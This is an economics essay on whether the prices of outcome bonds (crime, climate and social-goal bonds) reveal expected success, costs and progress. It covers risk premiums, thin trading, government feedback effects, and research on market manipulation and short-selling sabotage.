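Extracting a temperature forecast from the price requires knowing the size of the premium. Suppose a bond pays £100 plus £10 for each degree of warming, and its price, adjusted for interest, is £112. Investors expect one degree of warming if the premium is £2, but only half a degree if it is £7. Broeders and colleagues acknowledge that their pricing equation has two unknowns, the expected temperature and the uncertainty about it. They can estimate one only by taking the other from climate models or historical data, and they also need outside estimates of how many people are exposed and how much damage warming does.

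Chikhani and Renne (2021), in *Climate Linkers*, analyse an instrument closer to an outcome bond: a digital option, which pays a fixed sum if the temperature is above a stated threshold on a stated date and nothing otherwise. In their model, the price of an option on warming of more than 4°C in 2100, adjusted for interest, implies a probability about five times the real one. The option pays out when the economy is badly damaged and people are poorer. An extra pound is worth more to them then, so they are willing to pay far more for the option than its average payout.

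They find a smaller but still important effect for a bond whose repayment rises steadily with temperature. Investors would accept a yearly return about 0.7 percentage points lower than on an ordinary fifty-year bond with the same expected payment. Over fifty years, that difference makes the climate bond about 40 per cent more expensive.

Most outcome bonds would probably have the opposite bias, because they pay when something good has happened. Suppose booms and recessions are equally likely, and investors value a pound twice as much in a recession as in a boom. A goal such as lower poverty might be reached only in a boom. A £10 bond on that goal would have an even chance of paying but, ignoring interest, would sell for £3.33. A £10 bond on lower carbon emissions might pay only in a recession, when factories are idle, so it would sell for £6.67 with the same chance of paying. An official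 who read these prices as probabilities would think the emissions goal was twice as likely to be met as the poverty goal.

The sign of the premium may be unclear in advance. When Chikhani and Renne assume that warming does very little economic damage, the premium changes sign, because high temperatures then mostly accompany faster growth. In *An analytical framework to price long‐dated climate‐exposed assets* (2025), the successor to their paper, the premiums are again particularly sensitive to assumptions about damage. These results come from models and can't be checked against market prices, because such instruments have no market. Still, they cast doubt on the idea that a bond's price could directly show the chance of thirty years of nuclear peace.

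The premium should be smaller for a local goal. Burglary in one city has little to do with the world economy, and an investor with a few crime bonds among many other assets could almost ignore the risk. But active holders need large stakes to make their work profitable, so they can't spread their risk so easily. They will want a higher return, so their bids will understate the chance of success more than a small passive investor's would.

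### Adding deadlines

The most useful way for an issuer to make the price easier to interpret would be to sell bonds with a series of deadlines. The city could sell bonds that pay £10 in five, ten and fifteen years, each only if crime has halved by then, instead of a single bond with no deadline.

Officials could compare each of these with an ordinary bond from the same issuer that pays £10 on the same day. Broeders, Dimitrov and Verhoeven recommend a similar comparison, using ordinary bonds of similar duration, in *Climate-linked bonds as a catalyst for the green transition* (2025). Both prices reflect the same interest rate and much the same risk that the issuer will default, so dividing one price by the other cancels these out. With interest at 5 per cent, the prices might be as follows.

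| Deadline | Ordinary bond paying £10 | Outcome bond paying £10 | Implied chance of success by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | £7.84 | £0.78 | 10% |
| 10 years | £6.14 | £2.46 | 40% |
| 15 years | £4.81 | £2.65 | 55% |

The city could now see that investors give crime a 10 per cent chance of halving within five years, a 30 per cent chance of halving in the following five, and a 45 per cent chance of taking more than fifteen years or never halving. The price of a single bond without a deadline can't distinguish a likely but distant success from an unlikely but early one. For similar reasons, Broeders and colleagues favour issuing climate-linked bonds with several long maturities, from 30 to 50 years or more.

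These percentages still include a risk premium. They also depend on the issuer being equally likely to honour both kinds of bond, but a government might well repay its ordinary debts and try to avoid paying on an unpopular social target.

Deadlines have drawbacks too. Someone who could halve crime in eleven years would earn nothing from a ten-year bond, and if the goal is still far off as the deadline approaches, bondholders lose any reason to work towards it. Horesh's open-ended bonds avoid both problems. Issuing both kinds of bond might be a reasonable compromise, but it would divide a small market into even smaller ones.

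### Several targets on one scale

Horesh's two bond issues, one for crime at 40 units and one for crime at 30, already form a simple scale. If both had the same deadline, their prices would show how likely different levels of crime were.

Suppose one bond pays $10 if crime falls to 40 units and another pays $10 if it falls to 30. If they sell for $5 and $4 after an adjustment for interest, and traders are risk-neutral and passive, the prices imply a 50 per cent chance of reaching 40 units and a 40 per cent chance of reaching 30. There is therefore a 10 per cent chance that crime falls to 40 units but not to 30. If crime does fall to 40, there is an 80 per cent chance that it will go on to 30.

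Horesh takes prices of $5 and $4 to mean that the second ten units cost more than the first. Passive traders could agree on the same prices for almost the opposite reason. They may think the first cut is difficult and the next will probably follow from it, perhaps because a new policing method either fails completely or works very well.

Prices for more targets would give a fuller picture of the possible outcomes, including the chance that crime rises. But risk premiums could distort prices most for extreme outcomes. Chikhani and Renne find that the gap between prices and real probabilities widens as the temperature threshold rises. Prices for very ambitious social targets might be distorted in a similar way, so a price of 20p on a £10 bond would be weak evidence that the chance of success was exactly 2 per cent.

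### A parallel prediction market

Neither deadlines nor scales reveal what the work costs, but a prediction market might in one situation. Suppose a company buys the whole issue of crime bonds at £4 each and, once its purchase is public, contracts that pay £1 if crime halves trade at 60p. A £10 bond is then worth £6 before any deduction for work. The company paid £2 less than that, so it must expect its costs and profit, the figure Horesh wanted, to come to about £2 a bond, or £2 million for the issue.

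The comparison doesn't work once small investors trade the bonds. For a passive investor, one bond and ten of these contracts pay the same amount in the same circumstances. If the bond cost £5 and the ten contracts £6, traders would buy bonds and sell contracts until the prices met. The bond would settle at about £6 whether the programme cost £1 million or £2 million, so comparing the two prices would put the cost of the work at about zero.

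An issuer can learn about costs from a bid for a large block of bonds by someone who intends to work toward the goal, but it learns much less from everyday trading. It could also ask bondholders doing this work to publish what they spend. They might object, because a company that has found a cheap way to prevent burglary will want to keep it from rivals, but published accounts would show costs more directly than any price.

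The prediction market's own price also needs interpreting. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, studied what the price means when traders dislike risk and disagree about the odds. The price settles at an average of the traders' beliefs, but the kind of average depends on how they model attitudes to risk. In some of their models, richer and bolder traders have more influence. They also cite earlier work in which the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth. Under that weighting, if a trader with £9 million puts the chance of success at 20 per cent and another with £1 million puts it at 70 per cent, the price implies 25 per cent, while the simple average is 45 per cent. The lower figure is better if the rich trader got rich by forecasting well, but worse if the other trader knows more, for example from working in the city's police force.

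### Thin trading

All these methods need prices that are accurate to within a few per cent, and a market with few traders may not produce them. In such a market, an owner may offer bonds at $5.50 while the best buyer offers $4.50, and no one trades for weeks. Horesh's estimate for the first ten units of crime could then be anywhere from $4.5 million to $5.5 million. If the bonds for the next ten units are offered at $4.50 and the best buyer offers $3.50, the estimate for those units is between $5.5 million and $6.5 million. The increase in marginal cost, which Horesh puts at $1 million, could therefore be anything from zero to $2 million.

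Yu and colleagues note that prediction markets usually have fewer traders than financial markets, so orders can wait a long time for a match. Organisers therefore often add an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price at which it will buy or sell. An outcome bond issuer could pay for something similar, but its quotes would contain no information until informed people traded against them. Yu and colleagues also find that the order in which traders arrive can affect the final price, though this effect becomes negligible as the number of traders grows. In a small market, two groups with identical opinions could therefore arrive at different prices by chance.

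Investors also pay less for assets that are unfamiliar or hard to sell. Chikhani and Renne cite an estimate that when the United States first issued inflation-linked bonds, their yields were as much as one percentage point above the risk-free real rate. Outcome bonds would be less familiar and probably much harder to sell. If interest rates were otherwise 5 per cent, an extra percentage point of yearly return would lower the price of a thirty-year bond by about a quarter. Officials who didn't allow for this would think the goal was a quarter less likely than investors believed. The discount would probably shrink as the market matured, and officials could mistake the resulting price rise for progress towards the goal.

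### Price as a monitor of progress

Horesh's monitoring claim is more convincing than his cost estimate, because it relies mainly on changes in the price. Officials can allow for some causes of a change. If crime bonds rise from £5 to £6 when a city publishes the results of a trial to reduce burglary, and ordinary bonds don't move, traders have probably concluded that the trial went well. Analysts already study inflation-linked markets in this way to see how announcements affect expectations. Chikhani and Renne suggest using climate instruments to find out whether investors believe the promises governments make at summits.

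There is also some evidence that markets forecast well. In research on companies cited by Yu and colleagues, the mean squared error of expert forecasts was 25 per cent higher than that of prediction markets. But traders of a bond tied to a thirty-year social goal would get much less practice than forecasters of sales or elections, who soon find out whether they were right.

Investors would also need information to base their trades on. Suppose a victim survey costs £200,000, and an investor who pays for one learns that crime bonds trading at £5 are really worth £6. To make a profit, the investor must buy more than 200,000 bonds, a fifth of the issue, at close to £5. In a thin market the price would rise long before the investor had bought that many, so nobody would pay for the survey. The city would therefore have to keep collecting and publishing crime figures itself, and would save less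 on monitoring than Horesh hopes.

Traders might still make good use of the city's published figures, since they have a reason to look for mistakes in them. Chikhani and Renne cite research showing that temperature records received more scrutiny after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced weather derivatives in the late 1990s. Traders may also hear about trouble before officials do, for example when a project's best staff begin to leave.

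The price would probably work best as a warning. If the crime bonds dropped from £5 to £3 while ordinary bonds held steady, the city would have good reason to ask what had gone wrong. It would still have to find out whether a programme had failed or a large holder had needed cash. Once traders expect the city to step in whenever the price falls, they will factor that into what they pay.

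## Can a government act on the price without making it less informative?

Suppose the city promises extra police and youth workers whenever the price of its crime bonds suggests that it will probably miss its target. Traders who expect this help will pay more for the bonds, because the help makes the city more likely to meet the target. The price may then stay high when the city needs it to fall as a signal to act.

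### When help hides the need for it

Suppose a bond pays £10 if crime halves and nothing otherwise. Traders know whether the city's crime programme is going well or badly, but the city doesn't. Crime has an 80 per cent chance of halving if the programme is going well and a 20 per cent chance if it is going badly. If the city never responds to the price, then ignoring interest and risk, the bond trades at £8 or £2, and anyone can tell from the price how the programme is going.

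Suppose the city can send help that restores the bad state to 80 per cent and has no effect in the good state. If traders expect the help to arrive, they pay £8 in both states, so the city can't tell from the price when to send it.

If the city therefore does nothing when the price is £8, a bond in the bad state is worth only £2, so traders would refuse to pay more than that. But at a price of £2 the city would see the trouble and send help, making the bond worth £8 again. So no price in the bad state matches what the bond will be worth once the city has responded to that price. The city could avoid this by helping every time it sees £8, but that would waste money whenever the programme was going well, and the city could help every time without a bond market.

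If the help raises the programme's chance of success in the bad state only to 60 per cent, the prices are £6 and £8, and the city can act on the difference. But it must recognise that the £6 already includes the effect of the expected help. An official who thought the programme had a 60 per cent chance without help, and so withheld the money, would leave it with a 20 per cent chance. The expected help also shrinks the gap between the two prices from £6 to £2, so random trades can hide it more easily.

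Economists first met this problem in central banking. A central bank might try to keep private forecasts of inflation, including those implicit in asset prices, at its target. If it succeeded completely, forecasters would predict 2 per cent whatever was happening in the economy, and the bank could no longer learn from their forecasts what it had to offset. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found that strict targeting of this kind typically rules out a rational expectations equilibrium, in which traders correctly foresee the policy and the policy is the right response to their forecasts. They also found that looser rules tied to forecasts often allow several outcomes. They concluded that private forecasts may be useful, but that the bank ultimately has to rely on its own model of the economy.

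*The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets* (Siemroth, 2018) gives a general condition under which prices can still reveal what traders know. The asset's value after the policy response must keep moving in one direction as traders' information becomes more favourable. Values of £6 and £8 satisfy this condition, but £8 and £8 do not. Random trading sometimes helps because it stops the price from revealing everything. Informed traders can then still profit from what they know, and their trades make the price somewhat informative.

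### What the city already knows

Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, worked out how much a decision-maker needs to know independently of the market. Their example is a company board considering whether to replace its chief executive. A middling share price could mean that the chief executive is bad and shareholders expect a replacement, or that the chief executive isn't quite bad enough to replace.

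A crime bond could pose the same puzzle. Suppose help adds 30 percentage points to the chance of halving crime, and the city thinks this is worth the cost only if the chance would otherwise be below 50 per cent. A price of £6 could then mean that traders see a 60 per cent chance and expect no help, or that they see a 30 per cent chance without help and expect help to raise it to 60 per cent.

If the city also has an estimate from its own inspectors that is never more than 14 points out, it can tell which explanation is true. An estimate of 40 per cent rules out 60, so the true figure must be 30 and the city should help. Without the price, the same estimate would have left anything from 26 to 54 per cent possible, and the city wouldn't have known whether to help. If the inspectors could be 20 points out, however, an estimate of 45 per cent would fit both 30 and 60.

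In the model, the decision-maker's largest possible error must be less than half the effect of the intervention. Close to that limit, Bond and colleagues find additional equilibria in which a board watching its share price intervenes too often. When the error is well above the limit, there is no equilibrium. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers stop quoting prices because they would lose money.

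Official information and market information are therefore more useful when combined. If a city closed its inspectorate and relied on the bond market for monitoring, it might lose useful information from the market as well as from its inspectors.

The puzzle arises only when the response raises the bond's value. If the city reacted to bad news by cancelling its own programme, the price in the bad state would fall further below the price in the good state, and officials could tell the two states apart without inspectors.

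### Less reason to investigate

These examples assume that traders already know how the programme is going, but someone has to find out. Suppose the two states are equally likely. If the city never helps, an uninformed trader values the £10 bond at £5, and someone who learns the truth can gain £3 a bond by buying or selling. If traders expect help that restores the bad state to 60 per cent, the uninformed price is £7 and learning the truth gains a trader only £1 a bond. A £200,000 victim survey would then pay for itself on 200,000 bonds, up from about 67,000 without help. If help restores the bad state to 80 per cent, the bond is worth £8 in either state, so traders have no reason to pay for a survey.

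Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017), in *Selloffs, bailouts, and feedback*, describe this as a trade-off between getting information from a market and using it. In their model, informed investors are reluctant to make large, revealing trades in the bad state because an intervention would make their information less valuable. Everyone can gain if the authority commits to intervening less often than it otherwise would when trading gives the strongest evidence that intervention is needed, and more often when trading gives evidence that it isn't.

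Bond and Goldstein (2011), in *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices*, reach a similar conclusion from traders' dislike of risk. When a government acts on its own reports, it tends to help if things are worse than the price suggests. This protects traders from the part of the risk they can't see, so they trade more on what they know. A response based on the price doesn't protect them from that risk, because they can see the price too. The more the government relies on the price, the less they trade and the less informative the price becomes.

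For moderate interventions, Bond and Goldstein find that a government should commit to giving the price somewhat less weight than its information justifies. They suggest that it could do this by appointing a policymaker who is overconfident about their own information. A formal limit on how far officials may respond to the price could have much the same effect.

What the city should publish is less clear from these models. Bond and Goldstein find that when a government wants to help weak firms, disclosing its policy goals makes prices more informative, but disclosing its evidence about those firms makes them less informative, because traders then have less of an advantage. Siemroth finds that a policymaker whose actions have a large effect on asset values should publish its evidence before trading begins, because uncertainty about what it will do would otherwise deter traders. Publishing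 the city's goals looks sensible either way. Whether it should publish its crime data is harder to say, though bond traders probably need them, since few would pay for their own surveys.

Some of the research that traders do pay for will be about what the city will do rather than crime. *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* (2023) makes this point about inflation, which forecasters can't predict well without also predicting what the Federal Reserve will do. The city could try to make up for the lost incentive with a subsidy. Tetlock and Hahn (2007), in *Optimal Liquidity Provision for Decision Makers*, show that a decision-maker gains from subsidising trade in a thin market, because better prices lead to better decisions.

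### Committing to a rule

Even when help would restore the bad state to 80 per cent, the city could keep the two prices different by promising to help only nine times in ten, perhaps by drawing lots each time. The bond would then be worth £7.40 in the bad state and £8 in the good one. One failing programme in ten would get no help, but the city would know which programmes were failing.

The promise would be hard to keep. Once the city sees a price of £7.40, it knows the programme is in trouble and has a strong reason to help for certain. If traders expect it to do so, the price returns to £8 and the city can no longer tell from it that the programme is in trouble.

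*Market-Based Mechanisms* (Valenzuela-Stookey and Poggi, 2021) studies which rules work if a policymaker can make a binding commitment. In one example, an international lender announces how large an emergency loan it will give a country at each price of that country's bonds. The lender worries that if the loan size jumps at a particular price, a trader could trigger a large change with a small trade. It also worries that the rule might allow several outcomes, depending on what traders expect.

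Either worry alone barely limits what the lender can achieve, but to deal with both, it needs a rule under which the bond price never reverses direction as the crisis gets more severe. Under such a rule, small mistakes about how the market works also lead only to small changes in the result.

For the crime bonds, the city could use a sliding scale, with no help at £8, more as the price falls, and full help at some lower price. If half the help achieves half the improvement, and full help would restore the bad state from 20 to 80 per cent, three possible scales work out as follows.

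| Price at which full help begins | Price in the bad state | Share of full help given | Chance of success | Change in help if the price is 10p wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | £5.00 | 50% | 50% | 1.7 points |
| £5 | £6.00 | 67% | 60% | 3.3 points |
| £7 | £7.14 | 86% | 71% | 10 points |

Under the first scale, the city gives half its help at a price of £5, which raises the chance of success to 50 per cent and makes the bond worth £5. No other price is consistent with the rule. The last scale does much more for a failing programme, but the bond's price differs by only 86p between the two states, and a small error in the price changes the city's spending a lot. One of the gentler scales would suit a thinly traded bond better.

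All three scales give less than full help even though the price has shown that the programme is failing. The city could add more if its own inspectors found the same problem, but if traders expected it to do so every time, the two prices would move closer together again.

### Prices that help does not move

The city could also look for a price that its own response doesn't affect. It might issue contracts on an early sign of trouble, such as next month's truancy rate, and send help only after that month ends. Or it could watch bonds in a similar city that gets no help. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, points out that such comparisons are weak in crime policy because criminals may move next door and the neighbouring city may copy the policy.

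Bond and colleagues propose a prediction market on the intervention itself. The £6 price in the earlier example could mean either a 60 per cent chance without help or a 30 per cent chance with it. If a contract that pays £1 when the city helps is trading at 95p, traders expect help, so the underlying chance must be about 30 per cent. If it is trading at 5p, the underlying chance must be about 60 per cent. Conditional markets go further, because traders make separate forecasts with and without the policy.

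However, Bond and Goldstein find that adding securities can sometimes reduce what a government learns overall, even without the added problem of spreading a small number of traders across several contracts.

### Laboratory tests

No one can test these theories on outcome bonds, but economists have tested them on a similar problem in banking. Some banks issue bonds that turn into shares when the bank gets into trouble. Regulators could use the bank's share price to decide when the bonds should convert, but the conversion changes what the shares are worth.

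Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013), in *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*, ran 34 sessions with 424 students at Virginia Commonwealth University. In each round, ten traders had 110 seconds to trade an asset with an underlying value between $2 and $8. The right decision was to intervene if the value was below $5. In some sessions, intervention was automatic when the median price was below $5. In others, three students acting as regulators saw the median price and earned money for deciding correctly.

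When no intervention was possible, average prices were within about 20 cents of the underlying value. When an intervention would add $2, the automatic trigger made the wrong decision in 58 per cent of rounds with a value between $4.40 and $4.99, because traders who expected the extra $2 could push the price above $5 and so prevent the intervention. Regulators were wrong less often in that range, in 34 per cent of rounds, but they were also wrong in 50 per cent of rounds with a value just above $5, where the automatic trigger was seldom wrong.

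Davis and colleagues then added the prediction market that theory recommends. It brought asset prices much closer to the right level, and regulators made fewer mistakes over most of the range. But when the value was between $5.00 and $5.59, contracts that paid $1 if the regulator intervened traded at an average of 52 cents. Regulators could learn almost nothing from that price, and they made as many mistakes in that range as before.

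Interventions that took away $2 also led to errors. If the underlying value is $5.50 and traders expect no intervention, they will pay $5.50 and none will occur. If they expect one, they will pay only $3.50, which sets off the automatic trigger and proves them right. With values just above $5, the trigger wrongly fired in 67 per cent of rounds. Regulators were still wrong in 45 per cent, although in theory they could have worked out the value from the price. A city that promised to cancel its crime programme if the bond price fell below a set level could cause a similar collapse.

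Davis and Prescott (2017) ran a second experiment, with 18 sessions and 234 students. In one version, described in the Cleveland Fed's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018), each regulator had a 50 per cent chance of seeing the true value. Traders tended to act as if regulators always saw it, which led to frequent mistakes when regulators had not. Independent information may therefore help less than the theory suggests if traders overestimate how much officials know. In another version, regulators could pay to wait for better information, and they waited too often.

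Across both experiments, the automatic trigger did better when the intervention raised the asset's value, and regulators generally did better when it lowered it. Public help would raise the value of a crime bond, so the results favour a fixed rule over an official's judgement. However, the participants were students trading in two-minute markets, and neither experiment tested a sliding scale. Both triggers worked quite well when the underlying value was far from $5. This suggests that a city could more safely use the price to identify a disaster than to decide a borderline case.

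### When other people react

Others besides the city watch the price. If the bonds for a crime programme fell, a charity might leave it, making failure more likely, or an active holder might buy the cheap bonds and rescue the programme.

Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that prediction market prices can influence elections in this way, mainly through donors, party leaders and journalists rather than ordinary voters. Lasting price changes should matter more than brief ones. After the presidential debate in June 2024, the contract on a Trump victory on Polymarket, a large prediction market, jumped 11 cents but was up only 2 cents four hours later. After the attempt on Trump's life in July, it rose by about the same amount and stayed there. The paper doesn't measure whether either change altered anyone's behaviour, so the argument remains a hypothesis, but it suggests that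 a city should wait to see whether a fall in its bond prices lasts before responding.

Reactions to a price also make it harder to judge whether the price was accurate. Levmore gives the example of a teacher who warns a student that they will fail an exam. The student then studies harder and passes, which makes the teacher look like a poor forecaster. Levmore argues that a prediction can be properly tested only if people don't know about it or ignore it, or if it concerns a natural event that would have happened anyway.

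A city that responds every time the price of its bonds falls will have similar trouble finding out whether the warnings were right. If it withholds help at random one time in ten, it can check what happens in those cases. But with a single bond on a distant goal, it could take decades to collect enough such cases to learn anything.

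## Can traders profit from false prices or from harm to the goal?

A city that responds to its bond price gives people a reason to manipulate that price. The traders discussed so far made money by forecasting crime well or helping to reduce it. A manipulator instead trades at a loss to mislead the city, hoping to gain more from the decision that follows. A saboteur bets that the crime programme will fail and then makes it fail. The two need different defences, because manipulation produces a false price, while a price that falls after sabotage may be accurate.

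### What a false price costs

Suppose the city will renew a security firm's contract only if the city's crime bonds trade at £6 or more, and well-informed traders think the bonds are worth £5. The firm buys 50,000 bonds at £6 to hold the price up. It overpays by £1 on each, so the manipulation costs it £50,000 on average. If the contract would bring in a profit of £500,000, the firm still expects to gain £450,000.

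The cost depends on how many bonds other people will sell at the inflated price. If holders who know the fair value offer 600,000 bonds at £6, the firm has to buy them all to keep the price up, and it loses £600,000 on average, which is more than the contract is worth. The city can raise the cost further by using the average price over three months, so that the firm has to keep buying.

The city could also make its decision less sensitive to the price. Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, studied a similar problem with paid experts. A city asks them about the risk of a storm before it decides how much to spend on flood barriers, but some of the experts have ties to builders, and others own land that the barriers would devalue. No payment scheme with a finite budget can guarantee that such interests won't distort the decision. In their simplest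 example, the worst distortion is roughly proportional to

γ × ℓ² ÷ (β × n)

where γ is the experts' total outside interest in the decision, ℓ is how strongly spending responds to their average forecast, β is the budget for paying them and n is the number of experts. Doubling the payments halves the distortion, but doubling the response quadruples it. Bond traders are not paid experts, so the formula doesn't carry over exactly. It does give the city another reason to prefer a gentle sliding scale to a sharp threshold.

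### Do manipulators attract their own correction?

Hanson has long argued that manipulators make markets more accurate. When the security firm overpays for crime bonds, anyone who knows their fair value can profit by selling to it, which gives people a reason to find out that value.

Hanson and Oprea's *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) models a market in which traders know that a manipulator may be present but are unsure what price the manipulator wants. Traders offset the push they expect on average, so it has no effect on the price. Their remaining uncertainty makes informed trading more profitable, as the noise trading described earlier does. Greater uncertainty about the manipulator's aims can therefore make the price more accurate on average. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post on the same research, concludes that rich manipulators with legislative agendas would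 be good for climate markets.

Laboratory results are mixed. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues asked observers who could see only the market to make forecasts. They rewarded some traders when the observers forecast a randomly chosen value. These traders tried to move prices, but they didn't make the observers' forecasts less accurate.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, gave manipulators more advantages. Eight ordinary traders each had a clue that was right two times in three. The manipulators knew the true value, had plenty of money and earned nothing from trading, only from observers' mistakes. They were able to make the prices uninformative and mislead the observers. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each version and deliberately favoured the manipulators, so the experiment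 shows that this can happen but provides little evidence of how often it would. A firm with a valuable contract at stake would have similar motives, though it would still care about its trading losses.

Deck and colleagues also found that unfilled offers to buy and sell remained informative, because the manipulators mainly influenced completed trades. A city could therefore look at all the unfilled offers for its bonds as well as the latest price.

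### Small pushes in 817 markets

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* by Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) is the largest field test of Hanson's argument. They ran their experiment in 817 markets on Manifold, a website where users traded a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations. In each market, they randomly chose to bet the price up by 5 percentage points, bet it down by 5 points or do nothing. They excluded any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move. They recorded prices hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

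| Time after the bets | Gap between markets pushed up and markets pushed down | Share of the push that had reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Other traders corrected the false prices, but slowly and only in part. In markets with an above-median number of traders, a third of the distortion reversed within a week, compared with 17 per cent in the other markets. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37 per cent reversed. Almost half the distortion disappeared within a week when the same question was also on Metaculus, another forecasting site, although the statistical evidence for this comparison was weaker.

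A second experiment used 110 markets that ran on a currency redeemable for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi moved these prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Other traders again reversed only part of the change, even with real money at stake.

Hanson's model can be reconciled with this experiment because Manifold's users had no particular reason to suspect manipulation and little to gain from correcting a small error in a small market. Rasooly and Rozzi's own model provides another explanation. When traders treat the price as evidence, a false price changes their beliefs, which gives them less reason to trade against it.

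That could be a serious problem for a bond on thirty years of nuclear peace, since traders would have few other estimates to compare with the price. Bonds on crime would be easier to protect, because a city can publish regular surveys. But the experiment's bets were small enough to look plausible, and Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that much larger ones would persuade fewer people. The results don't show that someone could hold a bond's price £3 too high for two months.

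### One very rich trader

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) used computer simulations to study larger attempts to push the price. The simulated market had 100 traders betting on an election and one "whale", a rich trader who always valued the contract too highly. The other traders received a new, fairly accurate signal of the truth each round. The whale needed about 40 per cent of the market's money to cause a meaningful error in the price.

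Their mathematical analysis gives a simple rule for how far the price settles from the truth:

price error = whale's share of the money × whale's error

A large trader who holds 40 per cent of the money and trades as if the chance of success were 25 percentage points higher than it is raises the price by 10 points, or £1 on a £10 crime bond. The distortion lasts longer if the other traders are slow to change their minds. Mild herding, in which traders move their own estimates towards the market price, makes little difference, but extreme herding can make prices swing.

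A 40 per cent share seems hard to reach in a big election market, but a bondholder in the crime example needs more than that before the £2 million programme is worth paying for. Concentrated ownership therefore helps to solve free riding but also creates a trader large enough to distort the price. The simulation also assumes more frequent and accurate signals than traders would get about a distant social goal. With less information, a smaller whale might distort the price as much.

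A large trade isn't necessarily manipulation. Smart and colleagues mention a French bettor who staked $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket in 2024 and temporarily raised the odds of a Trump victory. Trump went on to win the election. An official watching the price in October could not have known whether the bettor wanted to influence opinion or expected to win the bet.

### Investors who hide what they know

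The security firm lost money on its bonds, but an informed investor can sometimes both mislead a city and make a trading profit. Reinstein and Song (2019) analysed an investor who alone knows whether a proposed policy is good, in *Listen to the market, hear the best policy decision, but don't always choose it*.

In a version with crime bonds, a new programme is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong programme would raise the chance of halving crime from 10 to 60 per cent, and a weak one would raise it only to 40 per cent, which the city thinks isn't worth the cost. The city plans to run the programme only if an investor who knows its strength buys bonds. Other traders expect the city to run strong programmes and drop weak ones, so the bonds start at £3.50, the average of £6 for a strong programme and £1 for a dropped one. But if the programme is weak, the investor can still buy at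 £3.50. The city then runs the programme, and the bonds are worth £4. The city therefore can't treat the purchase as a sign of a strong programme.

Reinstein and Song's remedy is for the city to commit to sometimes running the programme even after bad news. If it promises to do so one time in three, the bonds start at £4. The investor no longer gains anything by buying them to promote a weak programme, but still gains £2 by buying before a strong one. The investor's purchases become informative again, although the city has to run a third of the programmes it knows are weak.

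They prove that some commitment of this kind nearly always works better than ignoring the market, if the policymaker had no strong view beforehand. The promise would be as hard to keep as the lottery in the previous section. Reinstein and Song suggest that governments already make rough versions of this promise when they sign early contracts or stake their reputation on a project, which makes the project awkward to drop.

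### Selling to provoke help

Large holders could also push the price down to obtain public help. Suppose a company owns 500,000 crime bonds worth £5 each. It sells 50,000 of them at £4, losing £50,000, and the city is alarmed by the fall in price and sends extra police. If the police raise the chance of success by five percentage points, the company's other 450,000 bonds gain 50p each, or £225,000. Unlike the honest traders in the previous section, who distorted the price because they expected help, the company creates a false alarm to get it.

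Yang and Zhu (2020), in *Strategic Trading When Central Bank Intervention Is Predictable*, modelled large investors who have no private information about the economy and who sell before a central bank decides whether to support the market. The bank expects the sales and allows for them, so on average they don't mislead it. The investors still sell, and they end up worse off than if the bank never intervened.

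The crime bonds help explain this odd result. If the city expects the company's sale to lower the price by £1, it will take a price of £4 to mean that a bond is really worth £5. But if the company then decides not to sell, the price will stay at £5, and the city will think the bond is worth £6 and send less help than it would have. So the company has to sell just to keep the city from overestimating the bond's value. In Yang and Zhu's model, the more help investors expect, the further prices fall beforehand and the more sharply they recover.

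This works only if the sales are secret. An issuer could require large holders to report sales, but not purchases, immediately. That would discourage false alarms without exposing an active holder who was still building a stake.

### Hanson's second objection

In the 2001 email that raised the problem of informed speculators, Hanson also pointed out that each sale of an outcome bond gives the buyer a reason to help the goal and the seller a reason to hurt it. The seller can profit from hurting the goal if other traders don't know how hard the seller will try. If the issuer sells the bonds once to their final owner, only the issuer has this incentive, but Hanson thought the worry grew with every later sale.

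The danger comes mainly from short selling, in which a trader borrows bonds, sells them and later buys replacements to return to the lender. Suppose a trader borrows 100,000 crime bonds and sells them for £6 each. The trader then damages the programme, perhaps by bribing its managers or spreading false stories about its staff. The chance of halving crime falls from 60 to 20 per cent, and the bonds drop to £2. The trader buys replacements for £200,000, returns them and keeps £400,000, less borrowing fees and the cost of the sabotage.

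The same fall affects other people very differently.

| Position before the chance of success falls from 60% to 20% | Gain or loss from the fall |
|---|---|
| Owns 100,000 bonds | Loses £400,000 |
| Has sold 100,000 bonds of their own and owns no others | Nothing |
| Has sold 100,000 borrowed bonds | Gains £400,000 |
| Owns 1 million contracts that each pay £1 if crime doesn't halve | Gains £400,000 |
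| The city, which has issued 1 million bonds | Expects to pay out £4 million less |

Hanson's wording is therefore a little too broad. Short sellers and the issuer gain if the goal fails, but someone who has only sold their own bonds does not. The issuer's temptation to escape its promise is a separate problem.

If other traders think there is an even chance of sabotage, they will pay only £4 for a bond, which reduces the saboteur's gain to £200,000 but does not remove it. An active holder with 100,000 bonds would also earn £400,000 by raising the chance of success from 20 to 60 per cent. However, wrecking a programme usually costs much less than building one, so a trader may be able to do far more harm than good with the same money.

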